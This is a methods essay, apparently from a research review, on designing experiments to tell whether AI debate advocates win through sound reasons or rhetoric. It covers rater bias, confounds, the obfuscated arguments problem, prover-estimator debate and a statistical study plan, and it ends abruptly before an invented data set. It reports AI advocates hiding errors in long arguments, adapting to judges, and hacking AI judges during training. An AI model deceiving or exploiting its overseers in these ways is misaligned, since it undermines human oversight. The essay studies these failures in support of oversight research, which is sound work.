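*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), an early experiment on AI-written answers, shows how much raters can miss. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions, some with deliberate flaws. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga. Crowd workers and 20 experts compared pairs of answers, and Wu and Aji converted their choices into Elo ratings.

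| Answer | Crowd workers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

Experts would prefer the long correct answer to the one with major errors 83% of the time by the Elo formula, while crowd workers would do so only 59% of the time. Crowd workers even favoured long answers with major errors over short correct ones. This is consistent with the finding that participants rated an AI's arguments for conspiracy theories slightly stronger than its arguments against them.

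The experts had weaknesses too. They rated a long answer with three minor errors about as highly as a short one with none. When Wu and Aji asked them about accuracy alone, the two answers still scored almost equally, at 1044 and 1040. These figures are rough, because the experts made only 200 comparisons and, though they had master's degrees from English-speaking countries, weren't specialists in the subjects. Still, a well-educated reader's accuracy rating can't replace checking the facts.

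Specialists did much better in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025). Three AI models took the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each wrote a legal judgment, and the official examining committee marked it. GPT-4o marked the same judgments, using criteria from the exam and a correct analysis of the case.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Substance, out of 90: committee | Substance: GPT-4o | Language, out of 10: committee | Language: GPT-4o |
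|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

The committee and GPT-4o roughly agreed about the language of the two better judgments, but they were at least 50 points apart on substance. GPT-4o gave every judgment 28 out of 30 points for its use of legal provisions, while the committee gave every one zero. The committee seems to have known that AI had written the judgments, which may have made it harsher. But that knowledge can't explain the specific mistakes the committee pointed to, such as citations of provisions that don't exist.

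The study has only three judgments and one grader, which is now old, so it can't show how well current AI models would grade. More recent work mostly tests whether AI models agree with ordinary readers. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between AI and crowd workers' rankings of arguments was at best 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an AI model agreed with the majority's choice of the more persuasive argument 72% of the time. A grader could do well on both tests and still fail to notice that an argument cites a law that doesn't exist, so anyone who wants an AI to score merit should first compare its scores with those of a committee of specialists.

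### Experts who like the style or the conclusion

The most serious objection to expert ratings is that experts may respond to the same things as the judges. Even the Polish committee was fooled at first, because the judgments looked professionally written until its members read them closely. Experts' own opinions may also bias their ratings. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) describes research in which people were more likely to call a logically valid argument invalid if they found its premise hard to believe. In an experiment described in *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022), people found an argument more persuasive the more they agreed with its conclusion, and the relationship was roughly linear. People who have spent years studying road pricing probably have stronger views on it than most.

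Raters' agreement with the conclusion is the easier problem to handle. The experimenter can ask raters for their view beforehand and recruit equal numbers from each side. Suppose every rater unconsciously widens the gap between the two cases by one point in favour of their own side. With four supporters of the charge and one opponent, the average gap is off by $(4-1)/5 = 0.6$ points, but equal numbers cancel the bias. If each advocate argues each side equally often, even an unbalanced panel doesn't favour the stronger advocate, although its bias adds noise.

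Style is harder to control for because an advocate brings the same style to every debate. Some experts can rate the original speeches while others rate versions rewritten in a uniform plain style. If the stronger advocate's lead in rated merit falls from 0.8 points on the originals to 0.5 on the rewrites, the raters were probably rewarding style, and the lower figure is the better one to use. This comparison works only if the rewrites preserve the content of the speeches.

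Checking claims one at a time also helps. A specialist who sees only the sentence "Traffic fell by a fifth" has little besides the traffic data to judge it by. Another rater can then judge whether the claims found to be accurate support the conclusion. At least one rater also needs to see all the evidence the advocate had, to catch misleading omissions.

Finally, the experimenter can calibrate the raters by mixing in cases with known answers, without telling them which they are. If the raters give arguments for the right answer an average of 3.6 out of 5 and arguments for the wrong answer 2.8, their ratings contain some information about the truth. If the averages are equal, the raters' scores for policy debates deserve little trust. Planting a few false claims, as Wu and Aji did, shows how many errors the raters catch.

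Calibration on factual cases may not carry over to ethics. Someone who spots the weak premise in an argument about a fire may be no better than anyone else at weighing cleaner air against the cost to poorer drivers. Forecasts are easier to test, because the experimenter can wait for the outcome and then check whether the experts gave higher ratings to the side that turned out to be right.

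## Confounds that no single design removes

An experimenter who combines ground-truth cases, argument swaps, restyling and expert ratings can still misread the results, because several confounds affect all of these designs. Most of these confounds typically bias results in one direction, so the experimenter can often predict their effect.

### General ability helps with everything

A newer AI model usually knows more, reasons better and writes better than an older one. It is therefore likely to be better at both finding sound arguments and rhetoric, so comparing the two models can't easily show which skill won the debates. The comparison also tends to make winning look like a better guide to the truth than it is. Judges may reach better verdicts with the newer model because it knows more, and this improvement may hide the harm done by its greater rhetorical skill.

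In this invented example, three models debate copies of themselves before and after training to win:

| Model | Elo rating before | Judge accuracy before | Elo rating after | Judge accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 60% | 100 | 58% |
| Medium | 100 | 68% | 200 | 66% |
| Large | 200 | 76% | 300 | 74% |

From one model to the next, accuracy rises by 8 points for every 100 rating points. Training raises each model's rating by 100 points but lowers accuracy by 2 points. A line fitted to all six results would still rise by about 5 points per 100, so someone who plotted them together might recommend the training even though it makes verdicts less accurate.

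The best remedy is to compare versions of one model, such as versions with different instructions or from different stages of training. In their training experiment, Kenton and colleagues started every run from the same model and used the same judge, so differences in starting ability can't explain their results. Elasky and colleagues compared different pairs of models, so they couldn't rule out general ability in the same way.

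Training can also change an advocate's general ability. Kenton and colleagues' solver began slightly worse at mathematics than the judge, which solved about 67% of the problems alone, but soon overtook it. Experimenters should therefore test how many questions the advocate can answer without a judge at each stage of training. It also helps to analyze separately the questions it could answer before training, because a gain on those can't come from knowing more answers.

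Two versions may also have had different amounts of training. Kenton and colleagues trained the debate version at a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower learning alone could delay when a model learns to exploit the judge, although it wouldn't obviously explain why debate also reached a higher peak accuracy. Comparing versions at the same win rate, as well as at the same number of training steps, would help rule out this explanation.

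### Advocates argue better for what they believe

Honesty training can make an AI model argue weakly for an answer it rates as false, which may explain some of the concessions in Jones and colleagues' experiments. These weaker arguments give correct answers an apparent advantage, because a model can usually identify the right answer to a test question.

Suppose that arguing for the right answer adds $t$ points to the win rate, and arguing for what the advocate believes adds $b$ points. If the advocate's own belief is right on a share $a$ of the questions, and the two advantages simply add up, discrimination is

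$$D = t + (2a - 1)\,b$$

With $t = 10$, $b = 15$ and $a = 0.9$, discrimination is 22 points, and 12 of them come from belief. If the advocate is right about only half the questions, the belief term is zero. If it is wrong about most of them, the term is negative and discrimination understates the effect of truth.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured this effect directly in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four AI models 300 moral and other disputed questions, five times each, and then asked again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a consistent answer. The models then debated both sides of each question, and another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their own view, and were also more persuasive on that side when they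 had no opponent.

The models argued at least as well against their own views as for them, according to another AI model, GPT-5-chat. It compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written on opposite sides of the same question, without knowing which side the model agreed with. It generally found the arguments against the model's own view clearer and more relevant, and judged that they cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

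Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and leads people to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which can look like quality, though they add that this may not apply to AI. Another explanation, that the judge shared the debaters' views, seems at least as likely. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its debate verdicts, whoever was arguing. If a model and its judge both think that obeying the law matters more than keeping a promise, the model can win on that side with a mediocre argument. Arguing the other side takes more evidence and a clearer explanation, and may still fail. Carro and colleagues also think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they still take the result as support for the idea that lies are hard to tell convincingly. That conclusion seems too strong, because the questions had no correct answers and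 the judge rarely changed sides.

An experimenter can reduce this confound by asking advocates for their own answers before assigning sides, and by including enough questions that the advocates get wrong. The experimenter can then calculate the win rate separately for sides that are right and believed, right and disbelieved, wrong and believed, and wrong and disbelieved. Instructions can also require advocates to commit to their side. Carro and colleagues (2026) required each debater to keep to a general position on the topic because they feared that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward the same position and only word it differently.

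Elasky and colleagues avoided insincere arguments by not assigning sides. But the wrong answers are then the model's own mistakes, which are more likely on hard questions, so arguments for right and wrong answers no longer cover the same questions.

### Judges start with opinions

A judge who already agrees with one side makes that side's advocate look skilful, and a judge who refuses to change sides makes a strong advocate look no better than a weak one.

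From 650 candidates, Rahman and colleagues chose 68 judges for their COVID-19 study, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones.

| Judges' general view | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream | One advocate | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Skeptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
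| Skeptical | One advocate | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one advocate. Among skeptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which they report could be due to chance. These figures don't measure how much each group learned from debate, which improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The difference between the groups comes almost entirely from the lone advocate, who misled the mainstream judges on balance and helped the skeptical ones.

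This came from how the judges reacted to disagreement. When the lone advocate wrongly opposed a correct first answer, mainstream judges abandoned that answer 60.5% of the time and skeptical judges 39.1%. When the advocate rightly opposed a wrong answer, it succeeded 77.5% of the time with mainstream judges and 72.1% with skeptical ones. Its discrimination in disagreements was therefore 17 points with mainstream judges and 33 with skeptical ones. That gap could be chance, since each percentage comes from only 40 to 76 sessions, but an experimenter who had recruited only one of the groups could not have seen it.

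Judges' general views are also a poor guide to what they think of a particular claim. The two groups began with nearly the same accuracy, and someone who believes that masks work can still be unsure whether homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. The experimenter should therefore recruit from both camps and also record each judge's first answer to the exact question.

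Rahman and colleagues extended the work to climate claims, but only with AI judges, so their evidence about people covers only COVID-19. AI judges aren't a safe substitute for people here, because even when given the backgrounds and beliefs of human judges, they were 78.5% accurate after COVID-19 debates, compared with 70.1% for the people.

Balancing cases that start from true and false beliefs makes the average fairer, but opposite changes in the two groups can still cancel out. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, debates mostly strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 started with, while a lone advocate weakened it. With a lone advocate, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the model started with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with the false one, so the average only moved from 51.5% to 48%. Debate barely changed the average either, so someone who saw only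 the averages would conclude that neither format had much effect.

Judges should also give their verdicts before they talk to one another. Otherwise the experimenter would be measuring the panel's make-up along with the advocates' skill. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates they had read. When all seven were copies of one model, minority judges who started with the correct answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while minority judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the correct one only 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

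### When delivery carries information

Content and delivery overlap, so argument swaps and restyling can't fully separate them. Even when every claim is held fixed, the judge can learn something from the order of a speech. In the warehouse case, an advocate who opens with the power log also indicates which of forty facts matters most.

Confidence can be evidence in the same way. Suppose an adviser who is free to choose an answer says "certainly" in 60% of the cases where the answer is right and 10% of those where it is wrong. If right and wrong answers are equally common, the chance that a "certainly" is correct is

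$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.10} \approx 86\%$$

Suppose an experimenter assigns an adviser's side at random and pays the adviser to win. The adviser says "certainly" in 60% of cases, whichever side is assigned, and that side is right in half of those cases. Random assignment has made the adviser's confidence useless as evidence of which side is right. A judge who trusts it will look gullible in the experiment, although trusting confidence may work well with honest advisers elsewhere.

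People with no side to defend are somewhat more likely to be right when they are confident. Among Carro and colleagues' human judges, 61.3% were right after a debate, but 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident were right. Advocates can weaken this link by making people more confident in wrong answers. In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream judges who started out wrong and stayed wrong became 20.0 points more confident after hearing one advocate, compared with 9.9 points after a debate.

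There is a good case for counting clarity, useful emphasis and calibrated confidence as merit. A reason can't improve the verdict if the judge can't follow it, and choosing the decisive fact out of forty requires understanding the case. An advocate who says "probably" when the evidence is weak also gives the judge a more accurate claim than one who says "certainly".

The objection is that a dishonest advocate can use all of these techniques. A wrong answer can be clear, and an advocate can learn to sound calibrated. If anything that helps a judge understand counts as merit, it also becomes too easy to call a persuasive trick clarity. Emphasis can even convey information unrelated to the verdict. Holland and colleagues prove this for a formal model in which one debater states probabilities and the other can challenge any that are too far off. The debater stating the probabilities can shift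 each one slightly without losing the debate, and these shifts can reveal more and more about a separate question as the rounds go on.

It seems best to classify the effect of delivery by comparing how much it helps advocates when they are right and when they are wrong. Suppose better delivery adds 9 points to an advocate's win rate when right and 5 when wrong. The 5 points gained in both cases are rhetorical, while the extra 4 reflect better discrimination between right and wrong answers, which makes verdicts more reliable. Those 4 points are as useful as better arguments to someone deciding whether to rely on the verdicts, but they still count as delivery for someone asking whether the advocate found better reasons. An experimenter can report the 4 points separately and let readers choose how to count them, but should say whether the advocates had any reason to be honest about their confidence.

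### Arguments too large to check

Ground-truth experiments mostly use questions that someone can settle quickly. In the warehouse fire, a single log is enough to refute the case against the heater. But researchers want to apply the results to questions such as whether a large computer program is safe, where the argument may have thousands of steps and nobody already knows the answer.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into a serious difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem, when they had people debate physics problems in 2020. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step. Telling the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere helped little, since a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound.

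Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example that uses an enormous number, the product of two primes. A quick test shows both advocates that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest advocate claims that it is prime, divides the range of possible factors into, say, ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. To refute this, the opponent has to name an interval that does. If only one does, a guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. After three rounds of splitting, the chance that every guess was right is only 1 in 1,000.

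The original argument for AI debate avoids this problem by assuming that the advocates have unlimited computing power. Real advocates have limited computing power, so experiments on easily checked questions probably make truth look easier to defend than it will be on questions that are harder to check. They may also lead readers to take a loss as a sign of poor reasons, even though an advocate can lose a large debate despite being right and knowing it.

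#### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules. One advocate, the prover, breaks the main claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. The prover earns a reward for getting the direction of the estimator's errors right, and earns more when the errors are larger.

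Suppose the prover hides one false claim among ten, all of which must be true for the main claim to hold, and neither advocate can tell which one is false. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. By that account, the main claim is still false. Whichever of the ten the prover disputes, the estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points, so the prover gains very little by hiding the error.

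The proof that this works depends on several assumptions:

- An honest prover can find a stable way to break up the claim, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only limited doubt about the whole.
- The honest prover can answer every smaller question that arises.
- The human judge is right about the final small claim.
- Training succeeds in producing an estimator that responds nearly as well as possible to whatever the prover does.

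Stability is the most restrictive of these. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it with a number $\rho$. If each smaller claim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being different from what the prover says, then

$$\text{probability that the conclusion changes} \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. To overturn it, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Here $\rho$ is 4, so a 5% doubt about each study means at most a 20% doubt about the conclusion. In a proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, $\rho$ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to sink the conclusion. (The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. A version from July 2026 corrects it.)

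An honest prover with only fragile arguments can lose under these rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because the judge can't tell true fragile arguments from false ones. But some advocates with sound reasons will then have low win rates, which makes win rate a flawed measure of merit. The guarantee also applies to the average over many questions rather than to each one. The proof's limit on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each extra claim per round, so the prover can't break a claim into many pieces at once.

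*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits with a simpler protocol. The first advocate breaks the claim into parts and says which are true. The opponent can win at once by showing that the argument is too fragile, and otherwise picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If the first advocate claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion when a majority don't, a random pick from the papers cited in its favour has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false example. If the advocate claims that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single false example would be enough to overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it.

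With $d$ rounds of splitting, the chance of catching a false claim is at least $\rho^{-d}$. For $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repeated debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. This bound holds for every question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. But Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Handling highly fragile arguments requires some further assumption.

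Both results are about idealised debates and assume that the judge gets the last small question right, so neither applies if rhetoric sways the judge on that question.

An experimenter can at least test for obfuscation on questions with known answers. For example, someone who has multiplied two large primes knows the factors, although neither advocate can find them. Including such questions, and others that depend on long chains of reasoning, would show whether the honest side's advantage shrinks as arguments become larger or more fragile. If it does, a good result on short questions shouldn't be extended to long ones. Elasky and colleagues got their results from programming and logic puzzles, and they treat the idea that those results apply to less checkable work as an untested hypothesis.

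### One advocate, one judge

Changing the judge can reverse a result even when the arguments stay the same. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges a false starting belief, debates raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. Depending on which of these judges it used, a single-judge study would conclude either that good advocates can correct a misinformed judge or that they make matters worse.

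The remedy is to have several advocates argue before several judges, and to treat the judges as a sample too. Suppose the stronger advocate raises judge accuracy by an average of 6 points across four AI judges, with a standard deviation of 8 points between judges. The standard error is $8/\sqrt{4} = 4$ points, and with so few judges the 95% margin of error is about 13 points. Running thousands more debates before the same four judges would hardly reduce that margin.

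Advocates may also adapt to the judge. In 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, models that were given a description of a judge whose views conflicted with their own often chose to defend the judge's side. Without such a description, they rarely abandoned their own view. If advocates can choose their side, a high win rate may just mean that they guessed which side the judge favored.

Training gives advocates a much better chance to adapt. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) follows AI models as they learn from the verdicts of AI judges. Between steps 101 and 150 of one training run, the judge accepted 97% of the wrong answers that were cut off by a length limit and 99.97% of the complete wrong answers. A judge that accepts nearly every wrong answer can hardly favour right ones, however well it told them apart before training began.

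Tests with advocates who haven't practised against the judge therefore tend to understate what rhetoric can do. The experimenter should measure discrimination again after the advocates have adapted, and then with judges they have never met. If an advocate's gains disappear with the new judges, they probably came from one judge's weaknesses. If the gains remain, the advocate may be giving better reasons or exploiting a weakness that all the judges share, and the experimenter can tell which only by using cases with known answers. Judges can adapt too, as the quiz takers did when they learned to distrust Claude's wrong answers, so it matters how much experience they have had with an advocate and whether they found out who was right.

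## Putting the designs together in one study: a worked plan

One study can combine the designs so that each helps to interpret the others' results. The plan below compares a stronger and a weaker version of one AI advocate before human judges, to test whether the stronger version wins through content or delivery and whether its extra wins make verdicts more reliable.

| Part of the study | Conditions | Questions | Judgements |
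|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 2 finders × 2 deliverers × right or wrong side | 120 with known answers | 6,720 |
| Plain style | Strong or weak version × right or wrong side | The same 120 | 1,440 |
| Capped claims | Strong or weak version × right or wrong side | The same 120 | 1,440 |
| Open questions | 2 finders × 2 deliverers × either side | 30 without known answers | 1,200 |

That makes 10,800 judgements, or eight from each of 1,350 judges. If each judge needs 20 minutes for all eight, base pay comes to about $8,100 at the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid.

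### The steps in order

**1. Pre-registered predictions.** The main predictions concern how much the strong finder's content and the strong deliverer's delivery each change discrimination. Two more concern whether the stronger version's lead shrinks in plain style or under the claim cap. The experimenter should also state the smallest change that matters, here 8.6 points of discrimination. Otherwise, the experimenter could present a null result from a study too small to detect a difference as evidence of equal gains. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise fixes its equivalence bounds in advance.

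Exclusion rules need exact numbers. Liu and colleagues registered a plan to drop people who failed a comprehension or attention check, without defining either check. They later added a limit of 400 words per minute on reading speed, which accounted for 29 of their 31 exclusions. They disclosed this, but a referee can't know whether they would have chosen the same limit before seeing the data.

**2. Screen the questions.** Each question has two answers and a file of evidence that only the advocates can read. People who read the whole file should agree on the answer, and people who haven't should be right about half the time. Khan and colleagues applied the first test by keeping only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. For the second, 40 pilot judges per question give a standard error of 8 percentage points, so keeping questions that 35% to 65% of the judges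 answer correctly is about as strict as the pilot allows. Taking all the questions from two or three fields makes it possible to find experts to rate the arguments later.

**3. Write the speeches.** The weak finder is an AI model that lists its evidence once. The strong finder is the same model producing 16 lists, and another model, which isn't given the correct answer, picks the most persuasive one. The weak deliverer likewise writes one draft, and the strong deliverer writes 16, from which the best is picked in the same way. Each deliverer writes from both finders' lists, using every item and adding none. The difference in skill would probably be larger if the weak and strong versions were instead one model before and after training to win.

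All four combinations face the same opposing speech, written by the weak version. Each side speaks once, in random order. Khan and colleagues asked for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. The same limits would work here.

For the plain-style arm, a model rewrites both sides' speeches, and raters check that the claims survive. A double rewrite would help cancel side effects. For the capped arm, each finder chooses its best three claims, while the word limit stays the same so that length doesn't change too. The cap has to be low enough to exclude some claims. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made a median of seven checkable claims per conversation, so a cap of ten would have left most of those conversations unchanged.

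**4. Assign the judges and record their first answers.** Every judge in the main experiment reads eight debates, one from each condition, and never sees the same question twice. Röttger and colleagues allocated their paragraphs this way. Judges give an answer and a confidence rating before and after each debate, and don't learn who was right until the end. Comparing their first and second answers shows which judges the advocate corrected and which it misled.

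The study should not exclude judges for being wrong, since that would select for people who aren't fooled by false arguments. Khan and colleagues instead chose judges by how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers. Recruiting in stages also helps catch faults early. Liu and colleagues paused to check their data after 20, 80 and 160 participants.

**5. Experts rate a blinded sample.** Five experts rate the finders' lists for 40 of the known-answer questions and all 30 open ones. With two finders and two sides, that is 280 lists and 1,400 ratings, or about 70 hours in total at three minutes each. The experts don't see the speeches, the verdicts or the correct answers. Their ratings on the known-answer questions are used to calibrate their ratings on the open ones.

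The main experiment also includes a check for mistakes that requires no extra work. The weak version with its own content faces an opponent of exactly the same skill, so it should win about 50% of the time when averaged over right and wrong sides. A win rate clearly different from 50% would suggest an error in the randomisation or the scoring.

### How many judgements

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power). With win rates near 50%, an 8.6-point difference between two arms therefore requires

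$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.086^2} \approx 530 \text{ independent judgements per arm}$$

The average shift in the detective debates was 8.6 points, which may be an optimistic estimate because of how the experimenters selected the debates.

Treating one side and then the other needs far fewer judgements. If jargon adds 8.6 points to whichever side uses it, moving it from one side to the other changes the result by 17.2 points. Doubling the difference cuts the required sample to a quarter, or about 133 judgements per arm. Each intervention in the detective debates had only about 37 per arm, which gave it roughly a 1 in 3 chance of detecting an 8.6-point effect. Measuring a change in accuracy still requires some untreated debates.

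#### Why the main question needs more

A change in discrimination is an interaction, because it compares the stronger version's gain on right sides with its gain on wrong ones. In a balanced experiment with $N$ judgements, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a single verdict, which is about 0.5 here. The standard errors are

$$\text{simple difference: } \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad \text{interaction: } \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

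An interaction of 8.6 points therefore needs four times as many judgements as a simple comparison, about 4,240 instead of 1,060. That interaction corresponds to a change of only 4.3 points in judge accuracy. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that interactions are often smaller than main effects. An interaction half the size of the main effect needs 16 times the sample instead of 4.

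Fully crossing finders with deliverers doesn't raise this total of 4,240 judgements, because every judgement helps to estimate both the content effect and the delivery effect.

It is realistic to assume small effects, because stronger debaters raised judge accuracy only a little in the nine-task study by Kenton and colleagues. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people to detect a "medium" effect, which would be about 25 percentage points for two groups near 50%. They recruited 507, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy after two kinds of debate still ran from −15.0 to +13.3 points.

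#### Repeated questions and judges

All these figures assume independent judgements. But if 56 judges read debates about the same canoe, a quirk of that question affects all 56 verdicts. The stronger version may also have written one unusually good speech about it. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation, between questions, of the change in discrimination. With $Q$ questions,

$$\text{standard error}^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{Q} + \frac{4}{N}$$

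More judges shrink only the second term. If $\tau$ is 20 points, the study needs the following numbers to detect a change of 8.6:

| Questions | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 30 | No number is enough |
| 60 | About 14,500 |
| 120 | About 6,600 |
| 240 | About 5,200 |

The plan uses 120 questions and 6,720 judgements, which gives a standard error of 3.0 points. A referee should therefore check the number of questions as carefully as the number of judges. Khan and colleagues' 953 test judgements covered only 47 questions. Those were enough to show a large advantage for debate over a single advocate, but would be too few here.

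Using the same judges repeatedly does less harm if every judge reads every condition, because a judge who favours the first speaker does so in all of them. If each judge instead read eight debates from the same condition, and verdicts by the same judge had a correlation of 0.1, the number required per arm would grow by a factor of $1 + 7 \times 0.1 = 1.7$, from 530 to about 900.

The value of $\tau$ is a guess until a pilot estimates it. The experimenter should then simulate the whole study several hundred times and count how often the analysis finds the effect. *Roleplay-doh* (2024) did this with 300 simulated trials to choose its number of raters. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) gives a formula for interactions that performed well in simulations, but it is for outcomes on a continuous scale, and verdicts are yes-or-no.

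### The statistical model

A mixed model estimates the effects of the conditions while allowing for differences between judges and between questions. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that both need "random effects" if the conclusions are to extend to other people and other questions. For judge $j$ and question $q$, let $Y = 1$ if the judge picks the advocate's answer. The model is

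$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1F + \beta_2V + \beta_3T + \beta_4FV + \beta_5FT + \beta_6VT + \beta_7FVT + \beta_8B + \beta_9O + u_j + v_q$$

$$u_j = u_{0j} + u_{1j}T$$

$$v_q = v_{0q} + v_{1q}T + v_{2q}F + v_{3q}V + v_{4q}FT + v_{5q}VT$$

Each capital letter on the right, apart from $P$ and $Y$, equals +½ for the first option in the table and −½ for the second. With this coding, $\beta_1$ is the average effect of the finder across all the other conditions. Coding the options as 1 and 0 would make $\beta_1$ the effect of the finder for one particular combination of the other conditions.

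| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | The advocate's overall tendency to win |
| $F$ | Strong or weak finder: the content effect |
| $V$ | Strong or weak deliverer: the delivery effect |
| $T$ | Right or wrong side: how much truth helps |
| $FV$ | Whether strong content and strong delivery reinforce each other |
| $FT$ | Whether the strong finder's content helps right sides more |
| $VT$ | Whether the strong delivery helps right sides more |
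| $FVT$ | Whether content and delivery reinforce each other more on right sides |
| $B$ | Whether the judge's first answer agreed or disagreed with the advocate |
| $O$ | Whether the advocate spoke first or second |
| $u_{0j}$, $u_{1j}$ | How readily this judge sides with the advocate, and how well the judge tells right from wrong |
| $v_{0q}$, $v_{1q}$ | How easy this question is for the advocate, and how far it favours the right answer |
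| $v_{2q}$ to $v_{5q}$ | How the content and delivery effects differ on this question |

The most important terms are $FT$ and $VT$. Leaving out $v_{4q}$ and $v_{5q}$ would make the uncertainty in $FT$ and $VT$ look too small. Many published models include only the simpler $u_{0j}$ and $v_{0q}$. For example, the model of attitudes in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* adjusts for first opinions and has simple terms for each persuader and each participant. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) comes closer to $FT$ by testing whether the effect of a way of using AI depends on whether the AI was correct.

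For the plain-style and capped arms, one term for the version (strong or weak) replaces $F$ and $V$, and a second term marks the arm. The interaction between these two terms shows whether the lead shrank. For the open questions, the terms containing $T$ drop out.

The experimenter should convert the results to percentage points before interpreting them. The research-methods blog Data Colada warns that an interaction in a model like this can have the opposite sign from the effect on the actual percentages. To estimate the uncertainty, the experimenter can resample whole questions, refit the model each time and see how much the estimates vary. This keeps results from the same question together, and ignoring such groupings is a common mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations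 of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

A model this detailed may also fail to fit. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) cites simulations in which even a very simple logistic mixed model needed at least 50 groups of 50 observations. The main experiment has 120 questions with 56 judgements each, but only eight judgements per judge. The simulated studies should therefore test whether the model can be fitted, as well as the study's power.

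### What each pattern of results means

| Result | Most likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger version gains on right sides only | Its skill makes verdicts more reliable | $FT$ and $VT$ show whether content or delivery is responsible |
| It gains equally on right and wrong sides | Its extra skill is rhetorical, or it finds plausible material for any answer | Whether the difference between the gains is within the limit set in advance |
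| Its lead vanishes in plain style | Wording and tone produced the lead | If accuracy falls too, the original style was helping judges see the truth |
| Its lead vanishes under the claim cap | The lead depended on making more claims | Whether the extra claims helped right sides more than wrong ones |
| Experts rate its content highly but accuracy doesn't rise | The experts share the judges' tastes, or the judges can't use the better reasons | Whether experts gave higher ratings to right answers on the known-answer questions |

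A significant gain on right sides and a non-significant one on wrong sides don't establish the first pattern, because the two gains may hardly differ. Data Colada calls inferring a difference this way a very common error. It also shows that testing whether an effect disappears takes at least twice as many people per condition as finding the effect. Detecting a 70% reduction takes four times as many. The plain-style and capped arms can therefore detect the loss of most of a large lead, but not a modest reduction.

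### An invented data set, from start to verdict

Suppose the main experiment produces these win rates, each from 1,680 judgements split equally between right and wrong sides:

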